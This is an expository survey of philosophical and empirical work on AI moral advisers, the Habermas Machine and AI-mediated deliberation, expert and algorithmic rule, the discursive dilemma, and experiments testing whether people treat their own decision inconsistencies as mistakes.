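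His explanation of why a tutor's influence is acceptable relies on what he calls erotetic equilibrium. A person is in this state when considering any of an appropriate range of questions would not change her judgments, by her own standards. Suppose she believes that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone asks her whether a man knows the time if he looks at his watch at noon and it shows noon, but it has stopped without his noticing. His belief is true and justified, but most people conclude that he doesn't know the time. If she then changes her view of knowledge, the new view is hers, whether the question came from a philosopher, a program or her own thinking.

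In one example, a hungry man in a hurry is using a delivery app. Left alone, he would order fish from a good restaurant nearby, and he would make the same choice after long reflection. But a large banner showing today's most popular dish makes him worry about missing out, so he orders that instead. Koralus objects to the banner because the man would stop worrying if he were questioned further. The banner only added information, yet it moved him away from a judgment that was already stable.

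Nobody can consider every question, and anyone who tried would never reach a decision. Someone enjoying dinner with friends needn't ask whether there is better company at another table. In Koralus's view, communities of inquirers gradually work out which questions a judgment in their field should withstand. Personal AI systems would store these sets of questions. Users would own their systems, keep their deliberations private and choose which communities to learn from.

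The freedom to choose the questions is also a weakness. Eleanor's views on lamb might hold up under every question that a community of sheep farmers thinks important, but not under those of an animal-rights group. Koralus accepts that two people can reach different stable views, as a tutor and student often do. But if stability depends on which questions are asked, someone can keep almost any opinion by choosing questions that don't challenge it.

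### Which self should an adviser serve?

A personal adviser that gets to know its user could ask better questions, but it then has to decide which version of her to help. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, imagines an adviser that uses interviews and data about her behaviour to build two models, one of the user as she is and one of the person she wants to be. The adviser then helps her close the gap between the two.

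In Lang's example, a lapsed vegetarian who hopes to give up meat again asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. The adviser reminds her of her hopes, and she replies that she doesn't recognise herself in that description. There are three possible explanations:

- The adviser's models of her were inaccurate.
- The models were accurate, but her values have since changed.
- She still has the same values and is denying them because they are hard to live by.

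Lang calls the difficulty of telling these apart, and of responding correctly, the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that "drops anchor" holds her to the values she started with, so it may ignore a real change in them. One that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever she says now, so it may help her make excuses. Saying she never held the value suggests a mistake in the models, and saying she no longer holds it suggests a change, but a person making excuses can say either.

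Lang argues that an adviser should normally support the values a person endorses after deliberation. But it should remain open to challenges to those values, because a new value may begin as a feeling that the person can't yet defend. Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes it is wrong. An adviser that always sided with Huck's considered principles would have told him to turn Jim in.

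The adviser decides whether to keep or revise its models by reasoning with the user, which Lang calls co-reasoning. She contributes her experience and self-knowledge, the program contributes patterns in her past behaviour, and each must give the other reasons. The program might ask what she felt when it mentioned vegetarianism, or whether she had ever met a commitment that had seemed too demanding. A feeling that she has betrayed herself is some evidence of weakness of will, while a sense that the old value is now foreign to her is some evidence of real change. Neither sign is conclusive, since Huck Finn also felt guilty when he helped Jim escape.

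A sudden, large and poorly explained change needs more justification than a small one with an obvious cause. The adviser won't revise its models of her without a reason, though it doesn't forbid her to eat the meat. Lang admits that she may be unable to say why she values something differently today. The adviser should then wait for more evidence, and meanwhile its advice continues to serve her earlier self. This rule favours people who are good at explaining themselves. Someone who has changed quietly over several years could find that her adviser is still helping her become a person she no longer wants to be.

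Another drawback of helping people live by their own values is that some people's values are terrible. Lang considers a sincere eugenicist who favours coercive sterilisation. Developers could filter out such extreme views, and Lang hopes that regular scrutiny would weaken bad values more often than it strengthened them. But questioning might instead make the eugenicist better at defending his views.

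### Leading questions, disputed standards and lost time

Eleanor's adviser asked how the lamb had lived, and she decided to eat it. If it had instead asked, "If the lamb had a good life, didn't it have more to lose?", she might have eaten the potatoes. Both questions are fair, and neither contains a false statement or a faulty inference, so the assistant's tests of fact and logic would not show which one to ask.

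Proponents know that questions can steer people toward particular answers. Koralus says that a sophist can look much like a philosopher, and that even a good tutor's opinions guide which questions the student meets. Lang doubts that any Socratic program could be completely open about values, because something has to determine what it asks. This danger may be greater with questions than with verdicts, because a user can easily notice and reject a verdict but is likely to regard a conclusion she reached by answering questions as her own. Lara and Deckers count on this sense of ownership, since they expect people to feel prouder of such decisions and more motivated to act on them. They also expect users to trust the program's reasoning more than a human's, though that trust could tempt users to treat its hints as instructions.

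Proponents respond differently to the worry that these advisers will influence their users. Lara would let users interrupt to ask where the program's information comes from. Koralus relies on competition between systems that users control. Lang replies that friends and advertisers influence people's values all the time, and an adviser can at least do it openly and with consent. These answers are reasonable, but users can't object when an adviser leaves out a question they don't know about. Designers could borrow Raiffa's habit of approaching each judgment from two directions. If a user's answer depends on which question comes first, she should know that before she decides.

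The standards of good reasoning are also open to dispute. Lara and Deckers themselves say that someone who denies that consistency is good makes no logical error. If a user justified one act by everyone's happiness and another by respect for persons, their assistant would press the user to find a further criterion that reconciles the two. Many thoughtful people believe that morality contains several independent principles, and they would see this as pressure to adopt a different theory. Lara also holds that moral values must be justifiable from an impartial point of view, which an egoist would deny.

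Comparing a user's view with common opinion introduces its own bias. Lara and Deckers reject machines that make moral decisions partly because such machines could have kept nineteenth-century views on slavery from changing. But in many places at that time, their own assistant would have told an opponent of slavery that hers was not a common value. They intend such reminders only to make people think more carefully, but people with common views would get fewer of them. So the assistant can be neutral between the many people who share its standards of reasoning, but it can't be neutral about those standards.

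Questioning also takes time and effort. Landes and colleagues acknowledge that moral reflection is draining, that having one's inconsistencies exposed can be infuriating, and that people expect digital assistants to make life easier. A nurse with two minutes to decide whether to break a confidence may need an answer. Koralus's limit on the range of questions helps reduce this burden. Hills also thinks it is fine to trust others about facts, so an assistant can tell Eleanor whether fish feel pain and save its questions for what she should do about it.

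Lara hopes that users will come to value the questioning if the assistant presents itself as a midwife helping them deliver their own ideas rather than as an opponent trying to expose their ignorance. But he concedes that it will appeal only to people who share, to some extent, Socrates's belief that an unexamined life is not worth living. Those people probably already question themselves more than most.

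## Who should decide contested public matters

In the early 2000s, Americans argued about who should receive donated kidneys. The rules took account of how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would add. Critics asked whether the rules were unfair to older people, ignored urgent cases or disadvantaged some demographic groups. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the public consultations that followed, which led, after many rounds of feedback, to a new formula that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups praised the formula, but the process took 20 years.

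Even if an AI system proposed a better formula for allocating kidneys, many political philosophers would deny that this gave anyone the right to impose it. Patients can't opt out of the allocation rules the way a person can ignore an adviser that tells her what to eat. On this view, a decision that binds many people has to come from a procedure they can accept.

### Why being right doesn't make someone the boss

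In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people judge them better. But he thinks it is a mistake to conclude that those people should rule, and he calls this mistake the expert/boss fallacy. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. Even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to the government that rules them.

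Estlund distinguishes two things a government needs, authority and legitimacy. It has authority if its commands create a moral duty to obey, and legitimacy if it may rightly enforce them. Knowledge alone does not give it either one. Suppose Catholic doctrine is true and the pope knows God's will. An atheist who doubts this is mistaken, but it still seems wrong to coerce him for reasons drawn from Catholic doctrine. It likewise seems wrong to impose a program's decision on a patient who doubts that the program correctly identifies who deserves a kidney, even if it does.

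If one person's objection could block any law, no government would be legitimate. Estlund therefore ignores objections that depend on crazy or vicious views, such as the belief that one race has a right to rule the others. A justification must be acceptable to every remaining, or "qualified," point of view, including the many that are mistaken. His test is one version of public justification, the idea that people who exercise power over others owe those others reasons they could reasonably accept.

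When a hospital has one free bed, a proof that assumes the bed should go to the patient who will gain the most years of life can't justify the decision to someone who reasonably thinks waiting time matters more. But people who disagree about which criterion matters more may still be able to agree on how to choose between them.

If fairness were all that mattered, people could settle public matters by tossing a coin, which treats everyone equally because no one has any influence over the result. Estlund thinks hardly anyone would accept this for making laws, because people also want a procedure that tends to get things right. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer has a duty not to free a prisoner he believes is innocent if the trial was properly run. That duty doesn't depend on the verdict being correct, but it would disappear if juries reached their verdicts at random. In the same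 way, Estlund thinks a citizen could have a duty to pay a somewhat unjust tax that a working democracy had imposed after proper debate. For Estlund, democracy only has to be better than chance and the most accurate of the procedures that all qualified points of view can accept, even if a more accurate procedure exists.

Estlund applies the test to the proposal to give economists extra votes (*Expert/Boss Fallacy*, Cato Unbound, 2006). A reasonable citizen could worry that people with an economics education share some other trait that distorts their judgment, even after researchers have controlled for race, class, gender and religion. The economist Bryan Caplan replies that "because I know best" is a better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us", and that the appeal to acceptability comes close to a circular defense of democracy (*The Circularity of General Acceptability?*,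 Cato Unbound, 2006).

Estlund doesn't disqualify views merely for opposing democracy, which would make his argument circular. But a citizen who fears being ruled by ignorant voters is neither crazy nor vicious, so her objection to equal votes ought to count too. Estlund's best reply is that equal votes, unlike extra votes for economists, don't require anyone to accept that some citizens are better judges than others.

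One can also resist rule by experts without his test. *Political Authority and Expertise* argues that political questions are often so complex that nobody has robust enough expertise on them. Even if authority comes from helping people act on their own reasons, as Raz holds, citizens with different outlooks may have reason to follow different experts. *Authority and Expertise* argues that in a pluralistic society this is normally the case when citizens have reason to obey experts at all.

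### A right to competent decisions

Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, uses Estlund's question to challenge democracy. A vote is a small share of power over other people, so Brennan can ask what makes any fellow citizen his boss, even to a tiny degree.

Brennan asks readers to imagine three juries. One ignores the evidence, one relies on bizarre conspiracy theories, and one convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. He argues that it would be wrong to enforce any of these verdicts, even one that happened to be correct. It would still be wrong if other juries were careful, or if this one had decided its other cases well. Brennan concludes that it is unjust to use force to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to seriously change their prospects, on the basis of an incompetent decision. He calls this the competence principle.

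Voters choose governments, which regularly make decisions that bind everyone. Bad economic policy, for example, can turn a recession into a depression, and citizens can no more escape it than a defendant can escape a verdict. Brennan would therefore limit the vote to citizens who can show that they are competent. This is a moderate form of epistocracy, or rule by those who know. He argues that past exclusions based on race or sex were unjust because they had nothing to do with competence. Banning atheists from driving would also be unjust, but that wouldn't make every restriction on who may drive unjust.

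Brennan concedes that epistocracy seems to fail Estlund's test, since reasonable people could object to whatever standard of competence the state adopted. He claims only that it is the lesser injustice and would probably produce better results. Some theorists would keep universal suffrage but give educated citizens extra votes. Others would let everyone vote, then adjust the count with a statistical model that estimates what a better-informed public would have chosen.

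The prediction of better results faces a problem that Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, explain with statins, drugs that lower the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have more heart disease than people who don't, because those at high risk are the ones who take them. Political knowledge could work the same way. In this invented example, 1,000 citizens take a test of political knowledge, and having that knowledge makes every one of them ten percentage points more likely to vote for the better option:

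| | Pass the test | Fail the test |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent citizens | 400 people, 55% vote correctly | 100 people, 45% vote correctly |
| Other citizens | 100 people, 75% vote correctly | 400 people, 65% vote correctly |
| Everyone | 59% vote correctly | 61% vote correctly |

In this example, restricting the vote to people who pass the test would lower the share of correct votes from 60% to 59%, because affluent people are more likely to learn what the test covers but something else about their lives makes them worse judges of the question. Ingham and Wiens argue that nobody knows the real figures, because finding out would require agreement on which votes were correct. The lack of agreed correct answers also makes it hard to measure a moral adviser's reliability. Gibbons, in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, asks whether a similar objection applies to democracy itself.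 It may, since people who vote can also differ from those who don't.

Other critics doubt that a state could identify competent voters. *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022) points out that an exam can test knowledge but not whether someone is motivated to vote morally. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* argues that disenfranchising people for incompetence would devalue them in the eyes of others and so damage public discussion, especially if they belonged to disadvantaged groups.

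Brennan's jury examples are persuasive partly because the jurors admit how they reached their verdicts. The examples give good reason to overturn a decision known to rest on ignorance or prejudice, but a voter exam excludes people in advance, based on a prediction. Brennan's principle is strongest against officials, who have to explain particular decisions, and weakest against an electorate of millions, who don't have to explain their votes.

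### Rule by algorithm

If competence were all that mattered, the best ruler might be a program. *The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) uses "algocracy" for systems in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and so limit how far people can take part. A tax office that lets software choose whom to audit is already partly an algocracy, even if its staff still sign the letters.

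He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in them and understand them. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both, so he concludes that it threatens legitimacy even if the decisions improve.

Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has space. Unrelated products end up side by side, so workers need the software to find anything. Everyone knows what the system is for, but nobody can follow it in detail. That may be good enough for a warehouse, but Danaher thinks taxpayers should be able to examine and challenge the factors a program uses to find tax evaders, not just be assured that it finds them well. Trade secrets, machine-learning methods that even programmers can't interpret, and programs layered on one another make that difficult.

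Danaher doesn't recommend getting rid of the algorithms. They can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and a carefully built one might be less prejudiced than the officials it replaces. But he finds no easy way to keep these benefits while ensuring that the public can understand how decisions are made. If the law requires human review, the reviewers may not understand the program, or only specialists may, which would put experts in charge. Citizens could use their own AI assistants to explain official decisions, but most would have to trust whoever built the assistants. Danaher also notes that the best human–computer chess teams of the time were those whose human members deferred more to the computer. He allows that combining several partial remedies might be enough.

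Volkov (2025) replies in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity can help make a system illegitimate but is not enough by itself. Juries are evidence for this view. In many countries they deliberate in secret and give no reasons, yet people accept their verdicts because the evidence is public, the jurors are ordinary citizens and the defendant can appeal. An opaque program with similar safeguards might be acceptable for finding tax evaders, since later audits can show how often it was right. But no audit can show whether a program gave the right weight to age in allocating kidneys, so people have more need to see its reasons.

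### When majorities contradict each other

A tool can also leave the judging to the members of a group and only combine their answers. This looks more democratic, but it raises a difficulty of its own. Suppose a hospital committee has agreed to fund a new drug if it is effective (p) and worth its price (q), and not otherwise. Its three members vote as follows:

| | Is it effective? (p) | Is it worth the price? (q) | Should we fund it? (p and q) |
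|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee is inconsistent even though each member is consistent. Most members think the drug is effective and most think it is worth the price, yet most vote against funding it. The committee would fund the drug if it voted on the two premises and drew the conclusion from them, but not if it voted directly on funding. Legal scholars first noticed this problem, called the discursive dilemma, in courts with several judges.

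Voting on the reasons for a decision can commit a group to an outcome that every member opposes. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do it if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each worker rejects one of these claims and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each rejects a different claim, so every claim has majority support and a vote on the claims would commit them to the sacrifice.

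The method also affects how people vote. If the committee decides by premises, Member 2, who doesn't want the drug funded, can block it by pretending to doubt that it works, because that premise then loses by two votes to one.

### What a group has to give up

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. When two or more people judge at least p, q, "p and q" and the denial of "p and q", no method of combining their judgments can meet all six conditions below. For each condition, the last column shows what could happen to the drug if the committee's software dropped it.

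| Condition | In plain words | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The method works for any combination of views, provided each member's own views are rational | Members talk until their views line up, and the result depends on who moves |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference which member holds which views | The chair decides: Member 1 would fund the drug, while Members 2 and 3 would refuse |
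| Systematicity | The verdict on each statement depends only on the votes on it, and in the same way for every statement | Voting on the premises funds the drug, and voting on the conclusion refuses it |
| Completeness | The group accepts each statement or its denial | The committee requires a large majority and reaches no verdict, so the drug stays unfunded |
| Consistency | The group never accepts both a statement and its denial | The committee resolves both to fund the drug and not to |
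| Deductive closure | The group accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted | The committee calls the drug effective and worth the price, but refuses to fund it |

The proof is simple for a committee like this one. Under a method that meets anonymity and systematicity, whether a statement is accepted can depend only on how many members support it. Here p, q and "not both p and q" have two supporters each, so the committee must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", which implies p, a statement it rejected. Larger committees with an odd number of members have the same problem when the extra members' votes cancel out. With an even number, "p and q" can tie with its denial, so the committee must accept both or neither.

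Despite the theorem, majority voting avoids contradictions whenever an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every statement, all the yes votes are on one side and all the no votes are on the other. The group then adopts the views of the member in the middle. Discussion may bring people closer to this pattern, but it isn't guaranteed to.

List and Pettit find it unattractive to drop consistency or deductive closure, because the resulting judgments could hardly guide action. Groups do use the other four escapes. A company may let its directors settle conflicts, which gives up anonymity. A committee that requires more than a two-thirds majority on each of its three questions will never contradict itself, but in the drug case it won't decide anything either, which favors people who prefer the status quo.

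Giving up systematicity is probably the most reasonable escape. List and Pettit call the condition demanding, and it is natural to treat some statements as reasons for others. But people can disagree about which are the reasons. Member 1 may argue that the drug is effective and worth the price, so the committee should fund it. Member 2 may feel most certain that the hospital shouldn't fund it, and conclude that it can't be worth the price.

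Software for committees often asks members to score an option on several criteria and then calculates the result. This amounts to deciding by premises, and here it would let Member 1 prevail over the other two. So whoever configures the software chooses, perhaps without realising it, which members prevail when the votes conflict. The committee can become consistent by overruling its majority on p, on q or on the conclusion, much as Mr. S. could repair his preferences in three ways. A group can at least choose its method before it knows how anyone will vote.

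### The Habermas Machine

Some tools help a group look for common ground before it votes. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Small groups, typically of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each round took about 15 minutes:

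1. Participants privately wrote a short opinion and gave their reasons.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. Another model used each person's opinion to predict how he or she would rank the drafts.
4. The program combined the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, to select drafts for the group. Participants ranked those themselves, and the winner went back to the group.
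5. Participants wrote private critiques of the winner. The program then produced revised statements, and participants ranked them and said whether they preferred the revised winner to the original one.

The researchers compared the program with people by forming 75 groups in which one randomly chosen member acted as mediator. The other members preferred the program's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals and couldn't revise their statements after criticism. The program also wrote somewhat longer statements, though people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

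Participants preferred statements revised using their critiques, choosing them over the originals 64% to 68% of the time in three further sets of groups. In another experiment, people also preferred the revised statement to a new one from a version of the program that hadn't seen their critiques, so they didn't prefer it only because it came later.

Ranking whole statements partly avoids the discursive dilemma, because the winning statement can be internally consistent, but the choice still isn't neutral. If the hospital committee ranked three statements, each matching one member's views, the winner would overrule the majority on one of the three questions.

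### Finding agreement or creating it

The experiments suggest that the program does some of both. After two-thirds of the rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. In about 60% of rounds, they also said their view hadn't changed. This looks like existing agreement that no one had yet put into words.

But some people did change their minds. The gap between the percentages of a group who agreed and disagreed with a position grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. The gap didn't change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions, so the mediation created some of the agreement. That isn't sinister in itself, since discussion is supposed to change minds, and groups moved in a similar way when a human mediator had written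 the better statement.

Participants' rankings in the same experiments can't show whether a group reasoned its way to common ground or was given wording everyone could accept. A sentence such as "any change to the voting age should be gradual and well supported" might please everyone because it doesn't address the dispute. Flechtner (2026) makes this criticism of the Habermas Machine in *The Deliberative Deficit*.

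Flechtner recommends a measure called the Deliberative Reason Index. Before and after a discussion, participants rate a list of considerations and rank some policies. The index rises when people with similar reasons favour similar policies, and people with different reasons favour correspondingly different ones. A group can therefore score well while disagreeing, if its members agree on how the reasons bear on the choice.

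Others object to the goal of agreement itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that a program built to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, in which consensus isn't the purpose of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They say that a group statement needn't express a single view, and that people may endorse one that fairly records where they still disagree.

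### What happens to the minority

To see how much weight minority views received, Tessler and colleagues measured how far each text agreed or disagreed with the position under discussion. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. In the statements revised after critiques, that weight rose to 0.36, more than the minority's share of the group. But participants' own opinions shifted more towards the majority. Majorities grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and minorities in 20% to 26%.

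A text can also lean towards a minority's position without including the minority's reasons. Outside raters thought the program's statements captured the majority's view better than those of human mediators, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that averages don't protect any particular minority. It proposes a voting rule that would guarantee minority groups some influence and let them avoid the statements they most dislike. The choice of rule can change the result. Suppose four people rate statement X at 6 out of 7 and a fifth rates it at 1, while all five rate statement Y at 4. X wins if the rule adds up the ratings (25 to 20) or counts first choices, but Y wins if the rule picks the statement whose lowest rating is highest (4 to 1).

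In their later paper, Tessler and colleagues treat this as an advantage, because designers can openly set the rule to give minorities more weight. They also prefer rankings to ratings, partly because people can exaggerate their ratings to get their way. Setting the rule openly is valuable, but on a contested matter the participants have a better claim to set it than the designers do.

### From experiments to public decisions

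The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people, chosen to reflect the UK population. It met online for an hour a week over three weeks and considered nine questions. On five of them, opinion tended to move in the same direction across the groups. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the prison population and from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, while opinion on Brexit did not change.

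Such shifts could mean that people found the better arguments or that the program was pushing them. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of a group's statements and the direction its members moved. That is reassuring, though a slant too small to detect in 200 people could still matter in a country where millions used the same program.

Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert testimony or fact-finding. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine doesn't inform participants and assumes they are already informed. If they share a false belief, the program may turn it into a clear and popular statement.

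People also have to be willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. The participants hadn't seen what such a system would produce, and experience might change their minds. But if a binding decision needs a procedure people can accept, their reluctance counts against using the tool, however good its statements are.

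Mediation software speeds up the mediator's work, but participants still have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes having AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This would spare participants that effort, but they would also miss the discussion, in which they might have changed their own minds.

Flechtner's experiments give some reason for caution about this idea. Groups of five AI agents, running on models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, discussed 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. Their discussions scored almost as high as human ones for respect and justification (2.94 against 2.98 out of 4). But even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, the agents' scores on the Deliberative Reason Index rose by only 0.029, compared with 0.099 for the human assemblies. The agents did best on a practical question about a bridge, and their scores fell on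 some ethically contested questions, including one about a policy on begging.

The agents also began with only about a third of the human groups' diversity of views. In a small pilot, Flechtner gave them profiles based on real participants' survey answers. This made their starting views more diverse than the humans', but their scores on the index didn't improve.

Flechtner found that the agents were polite and thorough but rarely defended incompatible positions or challenged each other's basic assumptions. A city council that judged AI representatives only by how respectfully and carefully they argued could easily miss that lack of real disagreement. These agents were talking to each other, so the results don't show that AI mediation fails among people. The agents also didn't represent particular citizens who could correct them, and newer models may do better.

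## Whether people see their own inconsistency as a mistake

A person with conflicting preferences can often leave them as they are, whereas a committee that votes both to fund a drug and not to fund it has to resolve the contradiction before it can act. On the instrument view, decision tools help people remove such conflicts, which is useful only if they want them removed. Savage did when he noticed that his answers to Allais conflicted. By Gilboa's test, other people's inconsistencies are irrational only if they too would want to remove them after noticing them, so researchers have shown people their own conflicting choices to see what they do.

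In 1974 Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem. Those who had broken the independence axiom then read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read an argument for breaking it. When everyone chose again, breaking the axiom was still the most common response. The choices were hypothetical and the sample was tiny, but other studies had similar results. In an early draft of *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) review this work and note that people often found the case for an appealing violation more persuasive than the case for the rule.

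*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that the economists Humphrey and Kruse have since replicated the result in two larger studies. In the earlier one, 147 people chose for real money. Sixty broke the axiom before reading an argument and 61 did so afterwards, but many of them were different people. The 60 who had first broken the axiom read Savage's argument, and 32 of them switched to obeying the axiom. The other 87 read Allais's argument, and 33 of them started breaking it, 31 in the pattern Allais had defended. Taken alone, the first group's changes would suggest that violations are often mistakes, but the second group's might suggest the same about obedience.

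### Asking people which rules they want

When an experimenter presents an argument, people may agree out of politeness. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to reduce this pressure by confronting people only with their own earlier answers. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, went through three stages:

1. They looked at pictures of rules, with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries, and decided whether each rule should choose for them or whether they would rather choose for themselves. Someone who accepted transitivity, and who picked A over B and B over C, would automatically get A over C.
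2. They made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. The researchers had picked lotteries that tempt people to break the rules.
3. Whenever someone had accepted a rule and then broken it, the program showed her the rule and her choices side by side. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything alone.

A random draw determined which answer counted for payment, so participants had a reason to take every answer seriously. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included a reversed version of each rule, such as "if A is preferred to B and B to C, then C is preferred to A", to test whether participants would accept any rule they were shown. Participants accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time.

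The last three columns of the table show what people did after breaking a standard rule they had accepted. The rows don't add up to exactly 100%, mainly because a few people did something else.

| Rule | What it requires | Accepted the rule | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Choose the same way when the same choice comes up again | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
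| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | If two gambles share a part, replacing that part in both doesn't change your choice | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | If you pick A over B, pick a chance of A over the same chance of B, other things equal | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
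| Dominance | Pick the lottery with the better chance of winning any given amount or more | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Across all 468 conflicts, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% and dropped the rule in only 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, but they don't claim that all are. They also found that accepting a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it. People who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had declined it, a difference that could be due to chance.

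The reversed rules test whether people simply give way to whatever rule is on the screen. When people resolved a conflict with a standard rule, they changed their choices 79% of the time. When they resolved a conflict with a reversed rule, they changed their choices only 36% of the time and otherwise dropped the rule.

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed this comparison. The original tests treated every conflict as separate evidence, although some participants had contributed many conflicts and others only one. After correcting for this, Bayle and colleagues found a clear difference between the standard and reversed versions for only two rules, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

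That doesn't show that the other four rules have no appeal. Few people accepted the reversed consistency rule, so it produced only seven conflicts, far too few for a fair comparison. The evidence on independence is stronger, because Nielsen and Rehbeck tested that rule again on 500 people online. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31% as well.

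Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, testing only independence of irrelevant alternatives. On average, people who had accepted this rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the reversed rule. The effect held up, although people left most violations uncorrected. The participants' approval of the rule is also hard to interpret. Since 78% accepted it and 51% accepted the reversed rule, at least 29% must have accepted both, and many of them probably hadn't understood what they were accepting.

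### A reason to break a rule

Dominance only tells people to take the better chance of more money, so it seems the hardest rule to reject. The current version of *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of lotteries that still gives people a reason to break it. The computer draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the same ticket determines what both lotteries pay.

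| | Tickets 1–18 | Tickets 19–38 | Tickets 39–80 | Tickets 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery X | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery Y | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries pay €30 on 20 tickets. X also pays €9 on 42 tickets and Y on 38, so dominance requires choosing X. The four extra winning tickets are worth 36 cents on average.

Now suppose a woman hates finding out that she would have done better with the other lottery. If she takes X and the computer draws ticket 90, she gets nothing and knows that Y would have paid €30. If she takes Y, she can miss out on at most €21.

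Whether this should change her choice depends on how fast her regret grows. If it is proportional to the money she missed, X is still better, because she misses €7.62 on average with X and €7.98 with Y. But suppose a miss twice as large hurts four times as much. Her expected regret is then the average of the squared misses:

- With X: 0.18 × 9² + 0.20 × 30² ≈ 195
- With Y: 0.20 × 21² + 0.42 × 9² ≈ 122

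She may well think avoiding the extra regret is worth 36 cents. She can understand the dominance rule perfectly and still choose Y, so she would learn nothing new from a program that flagged her choice as an error. In an earlier experiment with the same tickets and smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people chose Y.

Some theorists think a rational person would ignore regret. Others count regret as part of the outcome, as some do in Allais's problem, and on that view someone who chooses to avoid regret isn't being inconsistent. Either way, that person can give a reason for the choice.

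It is much harder to find a reason for the violations of dominance in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. One of their questions offered these two lotteries:

| Lottery V | Lottery W |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of $2 | 5% chance of $2 |
| 5% chance of $16 | 5% chance of $3 |
| 85% chance of $19 | 90% chance of $19 |

W gives at least as good a chance as V of winning any given amount or more, but someone who compares the prizes line by line will notice that $16 is more than $3 and may pick V. Herweg and colleagues compare such questions to optical illusions. Whether researchers find mistakes or deliberate violations therefore depends partly on which lotteries they use.

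Yet Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants corrected their choices least often when the rule was dominance. In about half of these conflicts they changed neither their choices nor their acceptance of the rule, although the program had shown them which option followed from it. Few of them can have had a considered objection to a better chance of more money. It seems more likely that they didn't understand the explanation or didn't want to spend more time on it.

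### Calling the rules "choice assistants"

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the earlier design made the rules look too attractive. A sensible rule looks better next to an absurd one, so they left out the reversed rules. They also called the rules "choice assistants", partly because their participants were mostly German students and Germans have a reputation for following rules strictly. Unlike the earlier design, theirs did not tell people that their choices were "inconsistent", and it let everyone reconsider all their answers, including people who had declined a rule or had never broken it.

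Average acceptance across the four rules tested fell to 61%, ranging from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence. The comparison with the earlier experiment is most direct for transitivity, because participants in both experiments saw the same picture of the rule. It was accepted by 83% in Ohio and 68% in Bonn. But the language, the country and the explanations also differed, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the new name.

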